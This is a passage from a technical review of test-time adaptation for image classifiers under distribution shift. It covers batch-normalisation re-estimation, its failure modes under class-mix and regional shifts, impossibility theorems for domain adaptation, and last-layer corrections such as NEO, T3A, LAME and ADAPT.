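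Several later methods try to make small batches work by changing how they blend the stored source statistics with the batch's own. *Unraveling Batch Normalization for Realistic Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) gives each normalisation layer its own weight, based on how far that layer's batch statistics are from the stored ones, and tests batches as small as one image. Others change the weight over time. *Skeleton-Guided Progressive Test-Time Adaptation for Thin Curvilinear Structures* (2026) starts close to the source statistics and relies more on each new image's own statistics as the stream goes on. Like Schneider and colleagues' formula, it expresses the source weight as a count, but its target side grows with the square root of the number of images instead of the number itself, so it moves away from the source statistics more slowly.

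### Recomputing for each batch or freezing

If the network recomputes its statistics for every batch, its prediction for an image depends on the other images in the batch, so the same photograph can get different labels in different batches. The original batch-normalisation method uses statistics stored after training to avoid this.

Freezing the new statistics solves the problem. Nado and colleagues computed them from the first 500 images of each condition and used them for all later batches. Accuracy and calibration were only marginally worse than with statistics recomputed for each batch, on both CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C. Most of the benefit therefore comes from matching the kind of shift rather than the exact batch. For the blurry camera, freezing is the better choice until the weather or the lens changes. The frozen values are then outdated, and the owner has to compute them again.

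Recomputing the statistics for each batch prevents errors from building up, because nothing carries over from one batch to the next. Guha Majumdar and Saha ran 256 batches of changing corruptions through a network without resetting it. When Gaussian noise came back after 160 batches of other effects, accuracy was 72.46%, the same as the first time.

Freezing a running average is riskier, because the average may not have had time to settle. In *Tempora*, Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo (2026) tested six methods that combine new statistics with gradient updates. They stopped each method's adaptation after a fixed amount of extra computing time, usually within about 20 batches. Five of the six then scored 0.1% on the remaining images, which is chance level for 1,000 classes. The sixth, which had kept its source statistics, scored 32.2%. Sreeram and colleagues attribute the collapse to running averages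 that had not yet settled. Nado and colleagues avoided this problem by freezing the full statistics of one large batch.

### Which statistics and which layers to update

The mean and variance should usually change together. Benz and colleagues found that updating both raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 48.7%, but updating only the mean lowered it to 37.2%, and updating only the variance lowered it to 34.2%. The edge channel from the earlier example suggests how updating the variance alone can lower accuracy. With the stored values, an average activation from a blurred image normalises to −1. If only the standard deviation changes, it normalises to (1 − 2)/0.5 = −2, which is further from zero.

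On CIFAR-10-C, however, updating only the variance raised the accuracy of a ResNet-20 from 68.2% to 79.3%, while updating both the mean and the variance raised it to 73.0%. Benz and colleagues do not explain why also updating the mean reduced the gain. Their results for larger images and more classes support updating both.

They also divided eight networks into thirds and updated the statistics in one third at a time. The table shows the accuracy of four of these networks on CIFAR-10-C, in percent.

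| Network | Unchanged | First third | Middle third | Last third | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 68.2 | 71.7 | 71.5 | 67.2 | 73.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 74.0 | 83.7 | 75.6 | 74.5 | 83.1 |
| WRN-28-10 | 78.4 | 82.1 | 83.8 | 79.1 | 86.8 |
| DenseNet | 76.7 | 86.0 | 79.2 | 76.9 | 87.6 |

Updating the first third of the layers helped most in seven of the eight networks. Updating the last third changed accuracy by between −1.0 and +1.6 points. This is probably because corrected early layers produce activations close to those of clean images, so the stored statistics of later layers are still roughly right. Correcting late layers can't undo errors from earlier ones.

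Nado and colleagues got a clearer failure when they updated only the final normalisation layer of a CIFAR-10 network, which then did noticeably worse than with no update. They conclude that one layer at the end cannot make up for errors accumulated through the earlier layers. They then trained a new version of the network whose only normalisation layer was just before the last layer. Re-estimating that layer's statistics recovered most, but not all, of the usual gain in calibration. The failure in the ordinary network therefore comes from the uncorrected earlier normalisation layers, not from the final one's position near the output in itself.

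Updating all layers is the sensible default. It worked best in six of the eight networks that Benz and colleagues tested. In the other two, updating only the first third of the layers did better, by 0.6 and 1.4 points.

### Where the method stands in 2026

For networks with batch normalisation, re-estimation is still one of the least computationally demanding corrections, but it is no longer the most accurate. Sreeram and colleagues tested ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C at the highest severity, in batches of 64. The table compares re-estimation with Tent and CMF, which also adjust scales and offsets by gradient descent. Tent minimises entropy, and CMF was the most accurate of the nine methods they tested on this network.

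| Method | Accuracy, no time limit | Time per batch | Correct predictions when batches do not wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged network | 18.2% | 38.7 ms | 18.2% |
| Re-estimation | 31.7% | 41.1 ms | 30.8% |
| Tent | 42.9% | 97.1 ms | 16.6% |
| CMF | 49.1% | 160.1 ms | 11.5% |

In the last column, a new batch arrives every 39.9 milliseconds and the network loses any batch it is too slow to process. CMF missed three quarters of the batches. Re-estimation missed fewer than 3% and had the best result of all nine methods under this condition. On out-of-focus images, however, its accuracy was 15.1%, lower than the unchanged network's 17.9%.

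Many newer methods include re-estimation. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) tested a method in which one copy of the network guides another. The method worked better overall when the guiding copy used updated statistics instead of fixed ones from the source data. *EmbodiTTA* (2025), designed for devices with little memory, computes statistics on a larger batch, which takes only a forward pass, and then adjusts scales and offsets on batches as small as one image. Outside image recognition, *Lightweight Test-Time Adaptation for EMG-Based Gesture Recognition* (2026) uses blended statistics to recognise hand gestures from electrical signals in the muscles. It processes a single sequence and updates the statistics as the signal comes in.

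Overwriting the old statistics is a problem if the network still has to handle the old data. In *Bridging the Gap between Continual Learning and Test-Time Adaptation with Domain Preview*, Li Combeau, Michel and Yamasaki (2026) trained networks on a series of labelled domains. Before training on each new domain, they let the networks adapt to unlabelled images from it. The results are medians over up to 18 adaptation methods, averaged over six benchmarks. For residual networks (ResNets and a close relative) that kept no old images, adaptation raised accuracy on the new domain from 30.4% to 56.4%, but accuracy on the domain they had just learned fell by 27.5 points. When the researchers sorted the test images by domain and gave each domain its own statistics, the drop was only 0.6 points. The old weights still worked, and most of the loss came from normalising old images with new statistics.

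An engineer can avoid this by saving a copy of the statistics for each domain, which takes little memory, but then needs a way to choose the right copy. Li Combeau and colleagues infer each image's domain from the averages and variances of its pixels and early activations. This worked for changes in appearance, such as noise, but could not separate domains that differed in content. *SPeaR* (2026) uses a simpler method, blending the stored statistics with those of each batch without ever overwriting the stored ones.

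The method's main limitation today is that many leading vision networks do not use batch normalisation. Vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them in parallel, typically use layer normalisation instead. Layer normalisation has no stored statistics to replace. *Matching High-Dimensional Geometric Quantiles for Test-Time Adaptation of Transformers and Convolutional Networks* (2026) points out that methods based on batch normalisation therefore do not carry over directly to transformers.

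Such networks can still suffer from shift. A ResNet-50 that Schneider and colleagues trained with group normalisation had an mCE of 72.4, which was better than batch normalisation with its old statistics (76.7) but much worse than with new ones (62.2). The order was the same for networks with 101 and 152 layers. The researchers suggest that corruption disturbs activations in both kinds of network, but that with batch normalisation part of the disturbance shows up in stored values that are easy to correct.

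Networks without batch normalisation have no batch statistics to recompute, but they are easier to adapt by other means. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) compared networks with different types of normalisation under difficult conditions and found that those with group or layer normalisation were more stable and failed less often during test-time adaptation. These networks don't depend on how the images are grouped into batches. Vision transformers usually have no batch normalisation, so their owners have to use methods that work on the features, last layer or learned parameters.

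## Why realigned statistics can make predictions worse

Re-estimating the normalisation statistics can lower accuracy, as it did for three of the six pairs in the first AdaBN trial. Burns and Steinhardt (2021) explained why in *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness*. Re-estimation exactly undoes a shift only if the shift multiplies a channel's activations by one number and adds another, and both numbers are the same for every input and image position. They constructed three kinds of shift that break this condition, and all three made the corrected network worse than the original.

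### When re-estimation is exact

Take a channel with mean μ and standard deviation σ on source data, and suppose the shift turns every activation x into ax + b, with a > 0. The target mean is then aμ + b and the target standard deviation is aσ. With these new statistics, the layer computes

(ax + b − (aμ + b)) / (aσ) = (x − μ) / σ,

which is what it computed before the shift. The edge channel from the earlier example fits this form, with a = 0.5 and b = 0. Changing the layer's scale and offset parameters can cancel the same kind of shift, as *Test-Time Adaptation for Non-stationary Time Series* (2026) points out.

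Re-estimation subtracts one number from all of a channel's activations and rescales them by another, so it can exactly undo only a shift that multiplied them all by one number and added another. Schneider and colleagues state the condition more loosely, saying that normalisation removes a shift that changes only the means and variances of the activations. But means and variances can also change when each input still produces the same activations, for instance because one class has become more common.

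Real shifts only come close to the exact form. Burns and Steinhardt also considered activations that become ax + b + ε, where the error ε averages zero, is uncorrelated with x and is never larger than r. If δ = r/(aσ) is below 1, the restored activation differs from the original by at most

2|x − μ|δ + (r/a)(1 + 2δ).

Restoring a channel's scale also multiplies its errors by r/a. If blur halves the channel's activations and adds errors of up to 0.05, restoring the scale raises those errors to as much as 0.1. If blur shrinks the activations to a tenth, the same errors grow to as much as 0.5.

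### A changed class mix

Burns and Steinhardt's simplest example has two equally common classes and one feature. The feature has a mean of −2 in the negative class and +2 in the positive class, with a standard deviation of 1 in each, so a threshold at zero misclassifies 2.3% of inputs. In the target data, 7/8 of the inputs belong to the negative class but nothing else changes, so the threshold still misclassifies 2.3%.

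The target mean, however, is 7/8 × (−2) + 1/8 × 2 = −1.5. Matching it to the source mean of zero adds 1.5 to every value. The negative class now centres on −0.5, and its error rises to 31%. The positive class moves to 3.5 and is almost never misclassified, but it makes up only an eighth of the data, so the total error is 27%. Matching the variance as well doesn't change the error, because it stretches the values away from zero and none crosses the threshold.

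To test this on images, Burns and Steinhardt re-estimated a network's statistics on only some of the classes in CIFAR-10-C. The fewer classes they kept, the lower the accuracy, and with a single class it fell below 50%. Keeping the stored values in the last 16 of the network's 37 normalisation layers kept accuracy high even with one class, but doing the same in the first layers instead did not help. The late layers' statistics depend more on which classes are present because these layers respond to patterns specific to a few classes, whereas early layers respond to edges and colours that many classes share. Keeping the late layers' stored values probably reduces accuracy very little when the class mix has not changed, since Benz and colleagues found that updating only the last third of the layers hardly affected accuracy on corrupted images.

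Accuracy falls most for the class that dominates a batch. Vianna, Chaudhary and colleagues (2024) suggest a reason in *Channel-Selective Normalization for Label-Shift Robust Test-Time Adaptation*. In late layers, the activations for each class form a tight cluster, and the clusters lie in nearly perpendicular directions. If a batch contains only dogs, its mean is the centre of the dog cluster. Subtracting this mean removes much of what distinguishes dogs from other classes, but hardly affects the features the last layer uses to recognise cats.

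On clean CIFAR-10 images in batches of a single class, re-estimating the statistics lowered a ResNet-26's accuracy from 95% to about 20%. Vianna and colleagues reduced this loss from 75 points to 8 by updating only selected channels. Before deployment, they pass labelled training images through the network one class at a time and record how far each channel's statistics move. The channels whose statistics move most keep their stored values, and the share of channels kept this way rises steadily from none in the first normalisation layer to all in the last.

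Keeping the same shares but picking the channels at random led to a loss of 22 points, so most of the benefit came from sparing the later layers. On the most severe corruptions, still with one class per batch, the selective method beat the unchanged network by 3.8 points, while ordinary re-estimation lost 42.2. The selective method needs labelled source images and takes about twice as long as re-estimation.

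### A changed part of the image

A batch normalisation layer pools all positions in an image, so a change in one region affects how it rescales the others. For example, a channel might have only two positions, left and right. On the left, the values of two equally common classes centre on 2 and 6, each with a standard deviation of 1. On the right, both classes centre on 4, so the classifier ignores that side and uses a threshold of 4 on the left.

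A black border now sets every value on the right to zero. The classifier works as well as before, but the mean over both positions has fallen from 4 to 2. Re-estimation maps the new mean onto the old one, so a value of 2 on the left becomes 4. The lower class is now centred on the threshold, so half of its images get the wrong label.

Burns and Steinhardt produced the same failure in trained networks by blacking out all but the central quarter of every image's area. Re-estimating the statistics lowered accuracy from 65.0% to 52.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 22.6% to 11.8% on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The class proportions had not changed, and the border rarely alters an image's correct label, so the loss can occur under covariate shift without label shift. They did not test a repair for this case. An owner who notices a border can crop it off before computing the statistics.

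### A changed mixture of inputs

A class can contain several types of input whose proportions change. In another of Burns and Steinhardt's examples, half of the negative class centres on −9 and half on −1, again with standard deviations of 1 and a threshold at zero. In the target data, the share centred on −9 rises to three quarters. The unchanged classifier's error on this class then falls from 8% to 4%, because fewer inputs are close to the threshold.

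For simplicity, the example normalises the negative class on its own. Its mean has dropped from −5 to −7 and its variance from 17 to 13. Restoring both moves a value of −1 to

(−1 + 7) × √(17/13) − 5 ≈ 1.9,

which is on the wrong side of the threshold. The error on the class rises to about 24%.

The same thing can happen on clean test images. Burns and Steinhardt trained their CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet networks on randomly cropped images, many with blank strips along the edges, but tested them on whole images without strips. In one early channel, the strips had produced a peak of activations near 0.5. Without that peak, the channel's mean was lower, so re-estimation raised all its other activations to compensate. The original network had already handled whole images well.

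They therefore tried computing the statistics on target images augmented as in training, for example by cropping, and then predicting on the unaugmented images. The table shows accuracy in percent. Stylized ImageNet contains ImageNet photographs with artificially changed texture and style.

| Test set | Unchanged | Re-estimated | Re-estimated with augmentations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.8 | 92.8 | 94.8 |
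| TinyImageNet | 63.8 | 60.3 | 64.0 |
| ImageNet | 76.1 | 75.6 | 76.0 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 63.2 | 60.9 | 63.8 |
| CIFAR-10-C | 72.3 | 83.6 | 86.7 |
| TinyImageNet-C | 24.7 | 40.1 | 41.8 |
| ImageNet-C | 38.1 | 46.9 | 43.3 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 7.1 | 10.2 | 8.4 |

Plain re-estimation made predictions worse on the four test sets that contain ordinary photographs. The augmentations removed almost all of this harm, but they also reduced the gain on ImageNet-C by 3.6 points. Burns and Steinhardt do not explain this reduction. It may be because standard ImageNet training rescales its random crops, which changes the grain of noise and the width of blur, while CIFAR-10 crops keep their scale. The owner of the blurry camera could compare re-estimation with and without the augmentations on source photographs with artificial blur.

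### Undoing a change of style

Burns and Steinhardt also explain why re-estimation works so well on corrupted images. Suppose green is evidence for "frog", and a corruption makes every image greener. A moderate amount of green is then no longer informative, and subtracting the new, higher mean ensures that only unusually green images count as evidence for "frog". Dividing by the new standard deviation strengthens responses that blur has weakened, such as those of the edge channel.

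They compare this to style transfer, which redraws one image in the style of another. Other researchers had achieved style transfer by aligning batch normalisation statistics between the two images. On this account, re-estimation turns the style of the target data back into that of the source data, so it should help when texture or other local image statistics change and do little when the content changes.

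The results in the table fit this prediction. Re-estimation raised accuracy on the corruption benchmarks and Stylized ImageNet and lowered it on ImageNet-V2, whose photographs have much the same style as the originals. In Schneider and colleagues' tests, it helped little on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. But re-estimation cannot undo every change of style. On Stylized ImageNet, it raised accuracy by only 3.1 points (43% in relative terms), and the network still misclassified nine images in ten.

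Burns and Steinhardt based part of their argument for this account on evidence that ImageNet classifiers recognise objects mainly by texture, and that part has since become weaker. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, removed one kind of information at a time from images in 16 broad categories. A ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they cut the images into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape. The experiment measures what the network's predictions depend on, not how its activations respond to a shift, so it doesn't rule out the style account. It does suggest that "local image statistics" is a better description than "texture".

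Schneider and colleagues also found that re-estimation does not help some networks on ImageNet-C. It lowered the mCE of a large network trained only on ImageNet from 66.6 to 56.7. When the same network was trained first on 3.5 billion Instagram images, its mCE barely changed, from 51.7 to 51.6, and the mCE of a larger version rose from 45.7 to 47.3. They suggest that training on very large datasets reduces the need for this correction.

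### Realistic streams

Laboratory tests usually apply one corruption at a time, and re-estimation works well in the standard test. Jiang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Based Instance Neighbor Discovery*, mixed 15 corruptions from that test in every batch of 64 images. With mixed batches, re-estimation lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 25.6% to 18.7%, though it still raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 57.4% to 62.0%.

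Their repair, called FIND, divides the images into groups separately at each layer. It computes each image's channel means, links the image to its most similar neighbour, and treats linked images as one group. Each group then gets a blend of 80% stored statistics and 20% its own. FIND reached 29.2% on ImageNet-C and 71.5% on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 21.9% and 62.4% for a method that blends without grouping, so the grouping probably accounts for much of the improvement.

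*Unraveling Batch Normalization for Realistic Test-Time Adaptation*, by Su and colleagues, reports the same weakness. In batches of 200, re-estimation reduced the error on CIFAR-10-C from 43.5% to 20.4% when the corruptions came one after another, but only to 33.8% when they were mixed. Small batches were more harmful. On ImageNet-C, the unchanged network had an error of 82.0%, compared with 70.8% for re-estimation in batches of 16, 83.1% in batches of four and 92.7% in batches of two.

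Su and colleagues attribute this mainly to small batches containing few classes. A batch of four images can include at most four of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so the class mix is extreme and differs from batch to batch. A running average over earlier batches cut the error for batches of four from 83.1% to 69.8%, but averaging adds both images and classes, so we can't tell from this result which matters more. They also assumed that images arrive in random order, whereas in a real stream even a large batch may contain few classes.

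In *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Bangladeshi Rice Leaf Disease Classifiers*, Paul (2026) studied a natural shift combined with a changed class mix, training networks on one of three photo collections of diseased rice leaves and testing them on another. Some photos were taken in a studio against a white background and others in the field. Re-estimating the statistics on the whole target test set made ResNet-50 worse for all six train-test pairs, lowering macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives every class equal weight, by an average of 0.119. EfficientNet-B0 got worse for four pairs and MobileNetV2 for three, so re-estimation did harm in 13 of 18 cases.

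The harm tended to be greater where the class proportions differed more (a rank correlation of 0.62). The 18 results come from only six pairs of collections, so this evidence is weaker than it looks, but it agrees with the two-class example. Paul also suggests that deeper networks are harmed more, but three networks are too few to show this.

Several methods try to prevent a stream's class mix from skewing the statistics. *Robust Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Scenarios* (2023) replaces each batch's statistics with a running average that starts from the source statistics. *Towards Real-World Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) keeps separate statistics for each class so that a common class does not dominate the overall statistics. Another option is to leave the statistics unchanged and correct the last layer's scores for the new class proportions. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*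 (2026), a survey, concludes that normalisation statistics alone may not be flexible enough for streams that keep changing.

### What the impossibility results imply

In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved that no method that learns from labelled source data and unlabelled target data is guaranteed to succeed if we assume only covariate shift and one of two other conditions. The first condition is that the source and target inputs have similar distributions, measured over regions where two classifiers from a chosen class disagree. The second is that some classifier in that class has a low error on both source and target data.

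The proof uses inputs that are points on a line. The source inputs lie at odd multiples of a small step, and all have the label 0. The target inputs lie at even multiples, so any interval contains nearly the same share of source and target points. No point occurs in both sets, so covariate shift holds whether the target labels are all 0 or all 1. A learning method receives the same data in both cases, however much unlabelled data it is given. Whatever it predicts, its error rates on the target inputs in the two cases add up to 100%, so in one of them it is wrong at least half the time.

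It can also be impossible to tell from unlabelled data whether a correction will help or harm. Ben-David and colleagues describe two tasks with identical inputs and source labels. In both, a method retrains the classifier with more weight on source points that resemble the target data. This lowers the error from 100% to nearly zero in one task and raises it from zero to nearly 100% in the other.

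Similar input distributions and a classifier that does well on both datasets are enough together, even without covariate shift. But this guarantee already covers a classifier trained on source data and then left alone, so it doesn't show that aligning features afterwards improves anything. Burns and Steinhardt add that the underlying bound says little about neural networks. If some network in the class makes no errors on either dataset, the bound reduces to

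target error ≤ source error + |target error − source error|,

which is always true. The version that can be estimated without labels replaces the last term with its largest value over all networks in the class, and for a flexible class that value is likely to be large.

Unlabelled correction can still work in practice. Ben-David and colleagues proved that bad cases exist, not that they are common, and they write that adaptation clearly works. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, later described settings in which unlabelled target data provably help, although this can require a very large number of samples. Stronger assumptions about the shift can also guarantee that correction works. If a shift multiplies and offsets each channel by fixed amounts, re-estimating the statistics recovers the original normalised activations, so the network makes the same predictions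 as before the shift. This does not contradict the theorems, because covariate shift alone allows many other changes.

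## Correcting the last layer

Vision transformers usually have no stored statistics to recompute, but like almost every classifier they end in a linear last layer. For an image with features h, this layer gives class k the score

score_k = w_k · h + b_k.

Here w_k holds one weight per feature, and b_k is an offset for class k. The dot product w_k · h multiplies each feature by its weight and adds the results. A correction can change the features just before they enter this layer, the layer's weights and offsets, or the probabilities that come out. The earlier layers don't change, so each image needs to go through them only once.

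Fine-tuning with labels shows roughly how much such a correction could gain. Iwasawa and Matsuo (2021), in *Test-Time Classifier Adjustment Module for Model-Agnostic Domain Generalization*, trained networks on several collections of images and tested them on one they had left out. On VLCS, a benchmark of four photo collections, the average accuracy was 72.5%. Fine-tuning only the last layer on labelled target images raised it to 82.9%, and fine-tuning the whole network on them raised it to 84.7%. Most of the gain came from changing the last layer alone, so the old features still held most of the information needed to classify the target images, and the original last layer was using it poorly.

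### Subtracting the average features

The simplest of these corrections is NEO, which Murphy, Danilowski and colleagues (2025) introduced in *NEO*. It has four steps:

1. Start with a mean m of zero for every feature.
2. Run a batch of target images through the network up to the last layer, and average their features.
3. After batch number i, set m to (i − 1)/i × m + 1/i × the batch average.
4. Subtract m from the features of each image in the batch, and pass the result to the last layer.

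If one feature averages 2 in the first batch and 4 in the second, m is 2 after the first and ½ × 2 + ½ × 4 = 3 after the second. Every batch counts equally, and there is nothing to tune. Batch size hardly affects accuracy. On images not used to compute the mean, ViT-Base (a vision transformer with 86 million parameters) scored 56.9% after batches of one and 57.0% after batches of 64. With batches of one, however, m equals the first image's features exactly, so subtracting it leaves zero and the prediction for that image depends only on the offsets.

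A little algebra shows what the subtraction does to the predictions:

w_k · (h − m) + b_k = w_k · h + (b_k − w_k · m).

NEO therefore has the same effect as lowering each class's offset by w_k · m. Suppose low contrast moves the features of all images in a direction that adds 2 to the score for "window shade" and 0.5 to the score for "dog". An image of a dog that scores 5 for "window shade" and 4 for "dog" gets the wrong label. After the subtraction, the scores are 3 and 3.5, so the image gets the right label.

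### Neural collapse

The shift in the average features is the target mean minus the source mean. NEO has no source images, so it assumes that the source mean is zero. Murphy and colleagues justify this with *neural collapse*, a pattern that Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020. If training continues long after the training loss has come close to zero, four things tend to happen:

- The features of images in the same class become almost identical.
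- The class means end up equally far from the overall mean and at equal angles to one another.
- The weights for each class point in the same direction as its mean, measured from the overall mean.
- The last layer picks the class whose mean is nearest.

These four properties do not determine the overall mean. Proofs that it lies at zero also require equally common classes, the usual cross-entropy loss, a penalty on large values, and features that training can set freely. Moving the mean away from zero by adding the same vector to all features does not improve any prediction, since the offsets could cancel it, but it makes the features longer on average and so raises the penalty. The total of loss and penalty is therefore lowest when the features are centred on zero, and the average shift then equals the target mean.

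Real networks meet these assumptions only roughly. Earlier layers produce their features, so training cannot set them freely, and training often stops before the collapse is complete. Murphy and colleagues measured the variation within classes, which would be 0 after a full collapse, for three sizes of vision transformer. It was 0.61 for the small network, 0.51 for ViT-Base and 0.46 for the large one. Their measure of how well the last layer agrees with the nearest-mean rule was between 0.85 and 0.92, where a full collapse would give 1. By their measures ViT-Base was the closest to collapse overall, yet it gained less from NEO on the full test sets than the other two, so closeness to collapse did not predict the gain among these networks.

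The assumption of a zero mean still worked well in a direct check on ViT-Base. Gaussian noise lowered the average cosine similarity between the noisy and clean features to −0.44, where 1 means the same direction. Subtracting the true average shift raised the similarity to 0.51, and subtracting the target mean instead raised it to 0.49.

### An uneven gain

On the same kind of noise, accuracy rose only from 57.0% to 57.7%. Both results can be true because a shift that adds about the same offset to every class's score can rotate the features a long way without changing any prediction, so removing it gains nothing. NEO helps when the average shift favours some classes over others.

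The table gives accuracy in percent before and after NEO, with 512 images per corruption.

| ImageNet-C images | ViT-Small | ViT-Base | ViT-Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 33.4 → 36.0 | 57.0 → 57.7 | 63.1 → 64.5 |
| Out of focus | 30.9 → 35.9 | 46.9 → 49.8 | 52.7 → 56.2 |
| Fog | 46.3 → 51.9 | 65.8 → 71.2 | 62.6 → 67.2 |
| Low contrast | 16.0 → 19.7 | 32.6 → 58.2 | 39.7 → 42.9 |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 39.6 → 43.2 | 55.6 → 59.2 | 61.1 → 63.1 |

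Low contrast accounts for nearly half of ViT-Base's average gain, and the gain over the other 14 corruptions averages 2.0 points. The 25.6-point gain on low contrast seems peculiar to ViT-Base, since the smaller and larger versions gained less than four points. FOA, a method that also moves the features back towards a source mean, showed the same pattern, with 54.5% on ViT-Base and much smaller gains on the other two.

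On shifts other than corruptions, NEO raised ViT-Base's accuracy from 59.2% to 60.3% on ImageNet-R and from 45.4% to 47.2% on ImageNet-Sketch. Both gains are about as large as the reported uncertainty. NEO did not lower accuracy on any of the 15 corruptions for any of the three networks, and its average accuracy on ImageNet-C was higher than that of all seven methods compared, including several that update parameters by gradient descent. It also added no measurable time on a small Nvidia device.

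If a network has batch normalisation, updating those layers as well usually works better than correcting the last layer alone. NEO raised a ResNet-50's average accuracy on the most severe ImageNet-C corruptions from 23.7% to 25.7%, while a version that also updated the batch normalisation layers reached 31.5%. However, that version did worse than the unchanged network on five of the 15 corruptions, including all three kinds of noise, whereas NEO alone did not do worse on any.

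Most of the gain comes from the first 64 images, and a single image raises ViT-Base's accuracy on the remaining images by 1.5 points. When Murphy and colleagues computed the mean from 50 images of one class, accuracy on the other 999 classes rose by more than three points. This test excludes the class used to compute the mean, which is the class that re-estimation harms most when a batch contains a single class.

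NEO-Continual handles changing conditions by computing m as a running average with momentum α, as re-estimation can. With a small α, m is slow to move away from its initial value of zero. After eight batches with α = 0.1, the initial zeros still have 43% of the weight. ViT-Base scored 53.3% with α close to zero, 55.1% with α = 0.1 and 56.6% with α = 0.5. However, a large α makes m depend more on the latest batch.

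### Rebuilding the class weights from target images

NEO changes only the offsets. Iwasawa and Matsuo's T3A also replaces the weights w_k. It treats each w_k as a template for its class and rebuilds it from target features.

T3A keeps a set of feature vectors for every class. At the start, each set contains only the class's original weights, scaled to length 1. For each target image, the network predicts a class as usual, and T3A adds the image's features, also scaled to length 1, to the set for that class. It then keeps only the vectors whose predictions had the lowest entropy, up to a limit. T3A averages the set to get the new w_k and uses the new weights to make the final prediction for the image.

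A network with two features might have the weights (1, 0) for class A and (0, 1) for class B. A shift moves many images of class A to (0.8, 0.6), where the network still labels them correctly, and moves one to (0.6, 0.8), where the network predicts B. After nine of the correctly labelled images have joined A's set, A's template is (0.82, 0.54). The mislabelled image first joins B's set, which moves B's template to (0.3, 0.9). The image then scores 0.92 for A and 0.90 for B, so T3A corrects the error.

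If A's set held only two images besides the original weights, A's score would be 0.84 and the error would remain. A wrongly labelled image moves the wrong template towards itself. T3A filters by entropy for this reason, but the filter doesn't help with confident errors.

On four benchmarks of unfamiliar image collections, T3A raised a ResNet-50's average accuracy from 68.6% to 70.1%. It raised average accuracy by 0.6 to 2.2 points for all ten networks that Iwasawa and Matsuo tested with default settings, including vision transformers. *Adaptive Domain Generalization via Online Disagreement Minimization* (2022), which proposes a rival method, found that T3A was the only one of its baselines to improve results on every dataset.

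T3A can still lower accuracy. On TerraIncognita, a dataset of wild animal photographs from cameras at different locations, it reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-18 with batch normalisation from 41.7% to 39.5% and that of a ResNet-50 from 45.8% to 44.6%. Re-estimating the normalisation statistics lowered it more, to 36.4% and 42.3%. T3A also needs enough images per class. When Murphy and colleagues gave it 512 images for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-C, most classes had at most one image, and ViT-Base's accuracy fell from 55.6% to 55.2%.

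Iwasawa and Matsuo also point out that the classifier can change with every image, so nobody can fully test its behaviour in advance. An owner who needs a fixed network could rebuild the templates once, test the result, and freeze it.

### Smoothing predictions across similar images

LAME leaves the last layer alone and corrects the probabilities. Boudiaf, Mueller and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation*. For each batch, LAME looks for probabilities that stay close to the network's own and also agree between images with similar features. If qᵢ are the network's probabilities for image i, zᵢ the corrected ones, and sᵢⱼ the similarity of images i and j, it minimises

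Σᵢ KL(zᵢ ‖ qᵢ) − Σᵢⱼ sᵢⱼ zᵢ · zⱼ.

The KL divergence grows as the corrected probabilities move away from the original ones, and the other term rewards agreement between the corrected probabilities of similar images. To find the solution, LAME repeatedly multiplies the network's probability for each class k by exp(Σⱼ sᵢⱼ zⱼₖ) and rescales the results so they add up to one.

For example, the network gives a blurry photo a probability of 0.45 for "dog" and 0.55 for "cat". One other photo in the batch has a similarity of 1 to it and probabilities of 0.9 for "dog" and 0.1 for "cat". The first step gives 0.45 × e^0.9 = 1.11 for "dog" and 0.55 × e^0.1 = 0.61 for "cat". After rescaling, "dog" has a probability of 0.65.

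This works if similar images in the batch share a class, as neighbouring frames of a video usually do. On three streams grouped by class or by video, LAME improved accuracy by 6.7 points on average, and by up to 15 on ImageNet-V2. Re-estimation tends to fail on grouped streams. Over these three streams and four others in random order, LAME raised a ResNet-50's average accuracy from 52.1% to 55.7%, while re-estimation in batches of 16 lowered it to 49.3%. With LAME, a vision transformer improved from 67.7% to 71.2%.

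LAME did not help on ordinary corrupted images in random order, where Boudiaf and colleagues found losses of about half a point at worst. In a random batch of 64 from 1,000 equally common classes, an image has about a 6% chance of sharing its class with another image in the batch, so its most similar neighbour usually belongs to a different class and is the wrong one to copy. Murphy and colleagues measured larger losses with such batches. LAME lowered ViT-Base's average accuracy on ImageNet-C from 55.6% to 54.2%, and its accuracy on low-contrast images from 32.6% to 24.9%.

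### Gaussian models for vision-language networks

CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images and their captions, has no last layer for a fixed list of classes. It converts images and phrases such as "a photo of a dog" into features in the same space, and predicts the class whose text features are closest in direction to the image's. The text features take the place of the weights w_k, so counterparts of methods like T3A can combine each class's text features with the features of its images in the target data.

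Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2025) do this in *Backpropagation-Free Test-Time Adaptation via Probabilistic Gaussian Alignment*. Their method, ADAPT, models the image features of each class k as a normal distribution with its own mean μ_k and a covariance matrix Σ that all classes share. The covariance describes how much the features vary and how they vary together. If all classes are equally common, the best score for an image with features x is

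μ_kᵀ Σ⁻¹ x − ½ μ_kᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ_k.

For a single feature with class means of 1 and 3 and a variance of 2, the two scores are x/2 − 1/4 and 3x/2 − 9/4. They are equal at x = 2, halfway between the means. The formula is still a linear last layer, with Σ⁻¹μ_k as the weights and the remaining term as the offset. However, it gives less weight to directions in which images of the same class vary a lot.

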